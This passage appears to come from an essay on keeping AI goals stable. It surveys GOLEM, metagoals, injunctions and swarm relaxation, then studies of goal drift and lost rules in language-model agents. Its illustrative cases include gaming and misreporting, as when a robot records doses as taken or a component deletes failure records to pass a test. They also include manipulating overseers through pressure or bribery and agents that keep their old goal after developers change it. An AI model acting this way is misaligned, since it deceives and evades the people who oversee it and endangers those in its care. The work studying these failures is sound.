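*Causal validity semantics* goes further by having the AI examine how its goals came about. If a developer meant to enter a limit of 4 tablets a day but typed 40, the AI should trace the 40 to a typing error and follow the developer's intention. In principle, it could correct an error in the design of its goal system in the same way.

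Both ideas depend on how the AI decides what counts as evidence. If the robot believed anyone's statement about its purpose, a visitor could redirect it. If it defined its purpose as whatever its developers say, it could achieve that purpose by pressuring them to say something convenient. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes a 2011 essay in which Yudkowsky himself raises a similar problem. An AI that maximises its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. External reference is meant to avoid this by treating the programmers' words as evidence of the goal, not as the goal itself, so the AI learns nothing about the goal from words it has extracted by force. Building a system that reliably makes this distinction is a further problem, and Yudkowsky's account is a design without a proof or working program.

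### Injunctions

The AI might also make a serious mistake before anyone has corrected its goal. To guard against this, Yudkowsky proposes injunctions, which are rules the AI follows even when it predicts that breaking them would turn out better. They apply to actions that the AI can recognise as bad without working out all the consequences. The robot might have one injunction against exceeding the maximum dose on the label and another against hiding medicine in food.

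Some injunctions have no exceptions, because an AI that decides to break one is more likely to be mistaken than right. Suppose the robot has misread a label or a symptom in 95 of every 100 cases where it concludes that a triple dose would be best. An absolute rule prevents those 95 mistakes but also blocks the 5 justified exceptions. This is worthwhile unless those 5 cases matter far more than the others.

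An injunction protects only against actions that someone thought to include. Yudkowsky also insists that a Friendly AI's safety must not depend on limited intelligence or false beliefs, so an injunction that works only until the AI finds a loophole isn't enough. The AI would have to understand why its own judgement is unreliable in the cases the injunction covers and agree that it serves the top-level goal.

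### Drift or choice

In May 2002, Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed on the SL4 mailing list about whether a top-level goal would survive repeated self-modification. Goertzel compared the problem to predicting the weather. He thought intuitions about the stability of such a complex system would very probably be wrong, and that the real study of goal stability would begin only when researchers could experiment with AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. In *Re: supergoal stability*, Yudkowsky replied that an AI improving itself makes choices. In his view, anyone who sees this process as random drift will overlook the forces that make it more than drift, and so will be unable to build a Friendly AI.

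The two views are compatible. An AI that checks every change against its goal is not drifting at random, but someone still has to work out how reliable those checks are over many changes. If each check has a 99.9 per cent chance of catching a harmful change, the chance of catching all of 1,000 harmful changes is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Neither Goertzel nor Yudkowsky had a system they could use to measure this rate.

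Six years later, in the blog post *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008), Goertzel described "goal drift", in which an AI's changes to its own code have unintended effects that gradually replace its goals. He said he had found new ways to think about the problem but had not solved it.

### GOLEM

Goertzel's main proposal for preventing goal drift is GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture), a framework that a developer can put around another AI design, such as OpenCog. He first described it in the blog post *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010). A friend had joked that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep reminding it of its original goals, and Goertzel realised that his design already contained one.

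Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) lists eight components. In a "fixed" GOLEM, they divide as follows:

| Component | What it does | Can it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Evaluator | Scores each possible future by how well it fulfils the goal | No |
| Tester | Checks how well a Predictor would have done in the past | No |
| Metaprogram | Runs the searches and installs the best programs found | No |
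| Historical Repository | Stores past actions, internal states and observations | Only its contents |
| Operating Program | Controls what the AI does now | Yes |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely a program is to lead to a given future | Yes |
| Searcher | Looks for better programs | Yes |
| Memory Manager | Decides which records to store or delete | Yes |

The Metaprogram chooses the Operating Program with the highest expected goal achievement. With P for a program, W for a possible future and G(W) for the Goal Evaluator's score, this can be written as:

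score(P) = Σ Pr(W | P) × G(W)

The formula is the same as the one for expected utility in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, except that it compares whole programs instead of single actions. For the home-care robot, a proposed change might go like this:

1. The Searcher finds two possible replacements for the current program. Program B checks on the resident more often. Program C saves time by recording every dose as taken without giving it.
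2. The Predictor estimates that the resident will be well on 90 per cent of evenings under the current program, 94 per cent under B and 60 per cent under C.
3. The Goal Evaluator gives a future a score of 1 if the resident is well and 0 otherwise, so the programs score 0.90, 0.94 and 0.60.
4. The Metaprogram installs B.

The robot has rewritten its behaviour without changing its goal. But this result depends on how the Goal Evaluator scores futures. If it used the medicine log, C would score highest.

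GOLEM uses different tests for its other parts. The Tester compares candidate Predictors with the stored records. In the 2010 version, the Metaprogram evaluates a Searcher by the quality of the programs it finds, and a fixed procedure divides computing resources between the searches.

Testing against the past works only for situations that have already occurred. Two Predictors might do equally well on 300 ordinary evenings but give different answers about what to do in a fire, and the Tester would have no basis for choosing between them. The Memory Manager, added later, creates another weakness because it can change and it controls which records the Tester will have. If it deleted the records of the evenings on which a Predictor failed, that Predictor would pass the test.

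### What the argument for GOLEM assumes

Goertzel calls a system *steadfast* if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long period. A later version of the definition also counts a system as steadfast if it stops acting. This is sensible for a dangerous AI, but a care robot that stopped acting would leave a resident without medicine.

Goertzel's 2010 post makes preserving the framework part of the AI's goal. It assumes that the Goal Evaluator works correctly and that nobody tampers with the hardware. Under these assumptions, he thought one could very likely prove that the AI would keep its framework while pursuing its goal. He had worked out part of a proof but published only the conjecture. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) offers "an informal but careful argument" that the design may be able to preserve its goals while radically improving its intelligence. In 2021 Goertzel still described implementing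 such systems as a later stage and warned that it may be hard to show that a GOLEM starting from OpenCog would improve at a useful rate.

Goertzel acknowledges that the first assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy, because it requires a Goal Evaluator that updates the goal as the world changes while keeping to its "spirit". He considers building the evaluator on the same design, but it would then need its own evaluator, a "Chinese Grandparent", and the series has to end somewhere. Another option is to base the evaluator on the combined wishes of many people. However, the AI would influence those wishes, so he expects the goal to evolve unpredictably.

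According to *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts with a formal goal, axioms describing its own hardware and software, and a program that searches for proofs. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, once it has proved that the change will increase its utility. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the machine can rewrite even the text of its goal. It keeps that text only because it judges changes by their effect on utility, which comes from a reward signal that it can't rewrite. The design applies Bostrom's argument. The proof requirement makes the protection strong in theory, but Goertzel calls the Gödel machine "obviously infeasible".

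*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents improve alongside the evaluators that judge their work. Only the software that does the scoring and coordination stays fixed. The system tests evaluators against known correct answers. When it replaces an evaluator, it erases the records that depended on the old one, much as Soar deletes work that depended on an outdated fact. The robot's top-level goal may have no list of correct answers to test an evaluator against.

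### Goals about changing goals

Goertzel also describes an adaptive GOLEM in which every component can change. It would learn more freely, but the fixed version seems easier to prove safe. He later became more doubtful about fixed parts. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he argues that the adaptable parts of a system will often find ways around the fixed ones, and that an advanced AI could persuade or bribe people to change a supposedly fixed part. He also doubts that a precise copy of human goals would be coherent, since those goals are ambiguous and keep changing.

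He proposes *metagoals* instead, which are goals about how the AI manages its other goals. One type is meant to keep the top-level goals stable, while another lets them change gradually. In the more flexible versions, the metagoal and the measure of how much a goal has changed can also evolve.

The mathematics for stable goals uses the Contraction Mapping Theorem, which is also the basis for the condition in MetaMo. Under this theorem, if each update brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed proportion, repeated updates lead to a single state, called a fixed point, that further updates don't change. Goertzel applies a probabilistic version of the theorem to the AI's possible states.

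The theorem guarantees that the goals settle, but they need not settle where the developers set them. Suppose x is the weight that the robot gives to the resident's health, with the rest going to comfort, and each round of self-modification changes it to:

F(x) = 0.8x + 0.1

The developers start with x = 0.9. The weight falls to 0.82, then 0.756, and after ten rounds it is 0.54. It approaches 0.5, as it would from any starting value. The update rule makes the goal stable but overrides the developers' choice. They would have to design F so that its fixed point was the goal they wanted, which requires specifying that goal correctly.

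For goals that change gradually, Goertzel also uses approximate versions of Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that a fixed point exists under different conditions. He calls his proofs rough sketches and recommends experiments with existing systems.

### Many weak constraints

Loosemore rejects putting one explicit goal statement at the top. He uses the name Canonical Logical AI for systems that reason with explicit statements, break a goal statement into subgoals and maximise expected utility, and he traces their handling of goals to Newell and Simon. In such a system, the wording of one goal is a single point of failure.

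His alternative, *swarm relaxation*, consists of many small elements that adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. A weak constraint influences the result, but other constraints can outweigh it. Motivation works the same way, so the system takes much more of the context into account.

Suppose the robot is considering whether to hide the tablet in some jam after the resident has refused it. Loosemore's system would not calculate a total explicitly, but a sum gives a rough idea of how the constraints combine:

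| Consideration | Weight |
|---|---|
| The resident should take the evening medicine | +6 |
| The resident has refused it | −4 |
| People should know what they are eating | −4 |
| The last tablet caused a rash | −2 |
| The resident's daughter wants a call if anything unusual happens | −1 |
| Total | −5 |

The robot does not hide the tablet. The total would still be negative if the developers had forgotten any one of the four objections. A robot whose only top-level goal was the evening dose would hide the tablet.

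Loosemore also attacks what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that many disaster scenarios involve an AI that reaches an absurd conclusion, hears its programmers object, and cannot consider that its reasoning might have failed. He says an intelligent AI would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities are unreliable, and that it sometimes has to cut a search short. He concludes that it would probably detect the contradiction in its design and change itself to become safe. The LessWrong version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, weakens this to "(probably) safer".

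In the LessWrong thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, readers disputed whether anyone holds this doctrine. One said that Yudkowsky did not believe it at all. Loosemore replied that Omohundro had accepted in conversation that it was implicit in the AIs they were discussing.

A more damaging reply was that an AI can recognise a mismatch between its goal and its designers' intentions without having any reason to correct it. People know that their desires evolved because they promoted reproduction, yet many use contraception. Loosemore's AI would correct itself only if its designers' intentions affected its goals, and Yudkowsky's external reference was designed to give them that effect.

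Another reader suggested that weak constraints could combine to favour something terrible, as they sometimes do in people. Loosemore answered that this would require thousands of constraints to fail independently at the same time. But constraints learned from the same experience can fail together. If the robot had trained on a ward where staff routinely hid medicine from confused patients, it might have learned neither of the two constraints weighted −4. The total would then be +3, and the robot would hide the tablet.

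Loosemore cites the existence of about seven billion humans, and the absence of any general-purpose logical AIs, as evidence that swarm relaxation works. Humans show that minds can be flexible and intelligent without an explicit goal at the top. They are weaker evidence that such minds keep their goals stable because, as Bostrom observes, people often seem happy to let their values drift. Loosemore did not present a working system, and he conceded in the discussion of his essay that he had not described swarm relaxation in enough detail to settle how such a system would correct itself.

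### Social motives

In *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Waser (2009) objects to an unalterable top-level goal based on what humanity would ideally want, because he thinks people are too diverse to have one consistent set of goals. Functioning societies show, however, that people can find enough common ground to live together. He therefore wants designers to define intelligence as including the desire to live and work in a community, and says that such AIs would pose no existential risk.

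That conclusion follows largely from the definition. Somebody could still build a capable problem-solver without social motives, whether or not Waser would call it intelligent. He also argues that ethical behaviour is an "attractor" for goal-driven systems, a state they tend to move towards, and that people behave badly because they lack foresight. This might hold for an agent that depends on others' cooperation, but it is less reassuring about one powerful enough to do without it.

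Waser's later, more concrete design, proposed in *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines* (2010), is a hierarchy with an unchanging, abstract top-level goal meant to be best for everyone, including the machines. At the bottom are reflexes resembling sensations and emotions, which bias the machine towards correct behaviour. For example, the home-care robot might have an automatic aversion to signs of pain, which would make it stop when the resident cried out, even if it had reasoned that it should continue. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Waser adds that a machine should be no more able to modify its moral emotions than people are to modify theirs.

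These emotions would work like injunctions, but their strength would vary with the situation. They could also misfire, as when a robot with a strong aversion to pain refuses to clean a wound. Hibbard described much of the research on ethical AI design up to 2012, including Waser's, as "closely reasoned but not mathematical".

### Education as well as original goals

Wang doubts that the top-level goal determines what an AI will do. In his 2012 paper *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, he holds designers and users responsible for the goals they give a system, but says that its derived goals are not guaranteed to be consistent with the given ones, except in highly simplified situations. He therefore questions discussions of AI ethics that focus on choosing the right "super goal".

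In NARS, two robots with identical programs and original goals could behave very differently. Suppose both have the goal "the resident takes the evening medicine", with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. The first trained in a home where patient reminders worked on 9 evenings out of 10, and hiding the tablet in food worked once in two attempts. The second trained in a home where these results were reversed. With the functions in OpenNARS for Applications, the expectations are:

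| Action | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Remind the resident | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Hide the tablet in food | 0.50 | 0.79 |

With a decision threshold of 0.6, the first robot reminds the resident and the second hides the tablet. Developers would not see this difference by inspecting the robots' original goals. To make the second robot behave like the first, they would have to give it different experience or add a goal that counts against deception.

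Wang accordingly gives a system's education as much importance as its original goals. Goertzel also values education, and worked with Stephan Bugaj on a theory of how an AI's ethics might develop. As *The General Theory of General Intelligence* summarises it, an AI would begin with erratic empathy, then learn social conventions, and later reason about ethical principles for itself. At the most advanced stage, it would be open to revising even its deepest ethical beliefs. It might then correct its developers' mistakes, but it could also abandon a goal they had chosen well.

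Education is also an imperfect safeguard, because developers can choose what the robot experiences in training but not what it later learns from in the resident's home. If the family praises it whenever the tablet box is empty, it may learn to empty the box. Developers could stop it from learning after delivery, but it could not then adapt when the resident's needs changed.

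## Goals and subgoals in language-model agents with hand-built scaffolds

An agent built on a large language model receives most of the education that Wang emphasises before it receives a goal. A company trains the model on a vast amount of text, and a developer later states a goal in ordinary words. The model does the reasoning, and hand-written code around it, called a scaffold or harness, provides the memory, the planning loop and a way to delegate work. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that moving work from the model into the scaffold makes agents reliable.

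### A trained model in place of rules

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes language-model agents in terms borrowed from Soar and similar systems. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the paper's framework, CoALA, gives the scaffold a working memory for observations, intermediate results and active goals. Before each call, the scaffold's code fills a template with part of this memory and sends the text to the model. The code then reads the reply and stores the relevant parts, such as the name of an action. The agent chooses its actions in a repeating cycle much like Soar's.

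The language model replaces most of Soar's if-then rules. Given a text X, it assigns a probability P(Y | X) to each possible continuation Y, as if it contained a huge number of rules of the form "if the text is X, add Y". Programmers no longer have to write a rule for every situation, but they also cannot read the model's implicit rules, and the same text may lead to different actions.

These agents only loosely resemble older designs. CoALA agents divide problems into steps, as Soar does, but *Position Paper* (2025) points out that the framework specifies no formal equivalent of chunking and relies on prompts for retrieval instead of ACT-R's activation formulas. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), most agents in commercial use keep their current work in the prompt and their long-term records in an external store, and the code retrieves relevant items from that store at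 each step.

### One evening's run

Suppose the home-care robot is an agent of this kind.

1. The developers write "keep the resident well" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the scaffold includes in every call.
2. At eight o'clock, the scaffold adds the time and the latest observations and calls the model, which writes a plan: open the medicine cabinet, take out the tablet, bring it to the resident.
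3. The scaffold starts a subagent, a separate series of model calls with its own text to work from, and gives it the subtask "open the medicine cabinet".
4. The subagent chooses an action, reads the result and tries again until the door is open.
5. It returns a short report, and the planner moves on to the next subtask.

The top-level goal is a sentence in the prompt. A developer can read and edit this sentence, as in Soar, but the goal affects the robot only through how the model interprets the text.

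The subagent receives only text. It has no number for how much an open cabinet is worth unless the developers add one, so a lot depends on how the subtask is worded. If the subtask is only "open the medicine cabinet", the subagent cannot tell that a visitor carrying the medicine makes its work pointless. Adding "so that the resident can take the eight o'clock tablet" might let a capable model work this out without a programmer having written a rule about visitors, though it is not guaranteed to. Soar needed such a rule to update the medicine's location.

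The scaffold also doesn't keep the subtask tied to its parent. The planner may cross the cabinet off its list when the visitor arrives, but the subagent carries on until some code stops it. Similarly, if the smoke alarm goes off while the planner is waiting for the subagent's report, the planner may not read about the smoke until the cabinet is open, so the developers need code that interrupts both. *Agentic Design Patterns* (2026) proposes a separate component, the Selector, to reprioritise goals as the context changes, alongside a Planner that breaks goals into steps.

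Fan and Lan compare features like these with the older mechanisms they resemble:

| Feature of a current scaffold | What it lacks |
|---|---|
| A checkpoint saves the agent's state | Soar's typed impasse and the substate for resolving it |
| A handoff passes a task to another agent | A BDI agent's lasting commitment and rule for reconsidering it |
| A guardrail restricts actions | MIDCA's diagnosis and authority to change the method in use |

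Fan and Lan count a handoff as a commitment only if the scaffold records why the task is still active and which events allow the agent to continue, delegate, suspend or abandon it. The subagent at the cabinet has neither record. Some specialised systems supply parts of this mechanism, but Fan and Lan found none that combined all of it in a form other agents could reuse. Their ratings are provisional because only one person assigned them.

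### What a summary leaves out

A model's context window is the most text it can read at once. When a long task has nearly filled the window, most scaffolds use *compaction*, in which a model writes a summary, the scaffold discards the older text, and the agent continues from the summary. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the summary is meant to include the original goal, completed actions, unresolved errors and likely next steps.

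*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured which instructions agents lose when their context is compacted into a summary. In one test, agents had to rebuild an existing program without copying it, deriving their version from it, or using the internet. These three rules appeared only in the first message, so after compaction an agent kept them only if its summary restated them. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

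Many of the lost instructions, such as "do not use the internet", are maintenance goals, whereas "build this program" is an achievement goal. The agent can reread its unfinished program on disk, but obeying the internet rule leaves no file to remind it of the rule. The robot might similarly remember to bring the tablet but forget to keep the other medicines out of a confused resident's reach.

This loss may not lower an agent's task score. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens, although earlier compaction gives an agent more chances to lose a rule. A developer who checked only whether the robot delivered the tablet would not notice that it had lost a rule.

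Salle and colleagues also tried saving the full text to a file and telling the agent where to find it. This did not raise any model's scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a test of reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A simpler protection is to put lasting rules in the system prompt, which the scaffold in these experiments restored after every compaction.

A summary can also make a plan look like a fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) explains that after compaction, an agent cannot tell a plan that the summariser wrote from something the environment established. Most of the 29 compaction prompts it surveyed ask for decisions and next steps, so "Next, fetch the medicine from the cabinet" could remain in the robot's summary after the visitor has brought the medicine. The paper proposes checking the summary against the history and removing unsupported entries.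 This is a form of retraction, but it happens only at compaction, whereas Soar deletes a plan as soon as a fact behind it changes.

*RECAP* (2026) instead trains the agent to write better summaries. It gives a summary more reward if the model then behaves as it would have with the full text. This training should preserve any rule that affects behaviour, but it would also preserve the agent's neglect of its goal if that had already begun.

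### Drift while the goal is still in the prompt

An agent may stop following a goal that it can still read. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this goal drift in agents managing a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set one goal, either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. No stock served both goals. The agents then received news of competitors' success, emails from dissatisfied investors, distracting technical questions and, once they had started to drift, praise. None of these messages directly told an agent to change its goal.

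The researchers calculated drift as:

drift = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_b is the share of the available money that an agent invests in line with its goal when under no pressure, and φ_e is the share in the test. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, drift is 0.2. A negative result counts as 0.

The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per condition. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift over 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. A stronger prompt, which described this as the agent's "one and only goal" and included an instruction to ignore the other, significantly reduced drift in every case.

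Another of their experiments is closer to goal displacement. The agent's goal was to minimise emissions, but its prompt told it to pursue profit first, as a step towards that goal, until the fund reached a certain size. The agent then had to recognise that this had happened, sell the fund's high-emission stocks and buy cleaner ones. The prompt included the strong reminder throughout.

All four models drifted more the longer they had pursued profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, and only occasionally failed to sell old ones. The agents were generally worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

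To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a meaningless message of the same length. Most models then drifted much less, so distance from the prompt does not explain the drift. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of these replies. The agents seemed to be imitating the behaviour in their context. This resembles the habituation that Yudkowsky described, except that the habit forms during a single run. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so the evidence is only suggestive.

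### Drift that one model inherits from another

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment task with models from 2025. They measured drift at each step, so an agent that corrected itself could return to 0:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total money

An agent with 70 per cent of its money in the right stocks and 30 per cent in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.3. The researchers ran each test with 10 random seeds. In some tests, a newer model continued from the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted.

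| Test | Models that kept or returned to the assigned goal | Models that had trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps of pressure | All the newer models | GPT-4o mini |
| 10 more steps, continuing GPT-4o mini's record | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, among others |
| Returning from a temporary goal after 32 steps | Most of the newer models, with low drift | Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
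| The same, continuing GPT-4o mini's record | GPT-5.1 | Most of the others |
| Developers replace the goal in the system prompt | GPT models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without it |

The newer models resisted outside pressure much better, but many of them copied another agent's mistakes. This complicates the advice to tell a subagent why it has a task. A planner could give the reason by passing on its whole record, but the subagent might then continue any drift in that record. A short statement of the parent goal avoids this risk.

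The last row of the table concerns correction. After the agents had pursued profit for 15 steps, the developers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions, but two of the models consistently kept pursuing profit. These agents had no stored goal to protect and may not have recognised that the prompt had changed. Bostrom argued that an agent that values its present goal would resist changes to it, but agents can also resist without that motive.

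Menon and colleagues found less inherited drift in a simulated emergency room, where only Qwen3-235B clearly failed to recover after pressure. They suggest that sorting patients into a queue was simpler than managing a fund. Every test involved only two goals, and the right choice was usually clear, so the results may not apply to a household with many competing demands.

### Telling drift from other failures

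An agent can fail to meet its goal because it switched to another goal, misunderstood its instructions or carried them out badly. In the investment task, several models correctly named the goal and bought the right stocks with new money, but kept the stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly told the agents to use their whole budget, including existing stocks. GPT-5 mini consistently succeeded with that instruction but made the same mistake when the researchers removed it, so its failure came from an ambiguous goal.

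Arike and colleagues tested for goal changes by asking each agent at the end of a run what its goal was. After a temporary goal combined with pressure, GPT-4o mini stated a goal different from its assigned one in most runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. These answers are consistent with the scores for the agents' investments, although a model's report about itself may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

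Obedience to the system prompt was a poor predictor of drift. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini, but it drifted in many of the other tests. The Gemini models usually followed the user, but they reliably switched goals when the developers changed the system prompt. A developer would have to test both how an agent handles one conflicting instruction and how it behaves over a long task.

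### Joining language models to older architectures

A classical interpreter could keep the goal record outside the model's text. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes a design in which a language model updates the agent's beliefs and selects its intentions, while a BDI structure keeps them explicit. For the robot, the interpreter could store the goal "the cabinet is open" with its reason and stop the subagent when the reason no longer held. The model would still have to recognise that the visitor's arrival removed the reason. Combining the two also takes more engineering, and waiting for the model may make the agent too slow for some tasks.

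Fan and Lan identify a hybrid BDI system whose explicit beliefs and intentions control what the agent does. Another system they review, Cognitive Control Architecture, records the agent's intentions as a graph, detects deviations from it and submits them to an adjudicator. This comes close to supplying the missing link between a subtask and its reason. Fan and Lan rate how fully a system implements a mechanism, and they do not claim that the mechanism improves performance.

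Hybrids divide the work between Soar and a language model in different ways. In the robot assistant described at the start, Soar keeps control and consults a language model for knowledge. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), a language model writes Soar rules from ordinary language, and a second component, also based on a language model, criticises the rules based on what happens when they run. This could reduce the labour of writing rules, but a mistaken rule could still give the robot a harmful subgoal. *NL2GenSym* says that such combinations largely lack robust experimental validation. The benchmark of translated logic problems for NARS does not involve goals. The argument that these hybrids protect against goal displacement therefore rests mainly on the older mechanisms, which may lose their benefits when combined with a language model.

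### Goals that no scaffold lists

Training also gives a model dispositions that can work like goals. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a written constraint that favoured one value over another. For example, one constraint was to save time by reusing a stored login check, and its opposite was to repeat the check before sensitive operations. The scaffold placed the constraint in the system prompt, and each agent completed 12 programming tasks in random order. In some runs, the code comments contained arguments against the constraint.

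GPT-5 mini was the most affected in this example. When its instructions favoured speed and the comments argued for security, it went from no violations at the start to breaking the constraint in all ten runs by the ninth task. It showed no comparable drift when the instructions favoured security and the comments argued for speed. In the first case, the comments appealed to security, a value the model had learned in training, which eventually outweighed the written constraint. Arike and colleagues had similarly found that pressure worked best when it appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest.

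Under pressure, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 disobeyed when told to leave personal data identifiable, while Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes disobeyed when told to make it anonymous. Saebo and colleagues used pattern matching to detect violations and a second model to judge whether they were deliberate. Even without pressure, some models broke the rule against using safer login methods, but the judging model found no explicit plan to break the rule, which suggests that they had simply failed to follow it. The programs were small, the constraints were somewhat artificial, and the study covered only values related to safety.

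A learned disposition can be better than the written goal. In the emergency-room test, the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, and an agent was counted as drifting if it put the sickest patients first. But an outsider can use the same disposition to redirect the agent. If the robot is instructed to leave the cabinet unlocked because the resident manages her own medicine, it might still lock the cabinet after reading a stranger's note about the danger of unlocked medicines.

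This limits the comparison with classical architectures. A developer can look up and change the baseline of CLARION's nurturance drive, but the scaffold has no setting for a language model's disposition to protect privacy. Saebo and colleagues had to infer that disposition by giving agents opposite instructions and comparing how often they broke each one.
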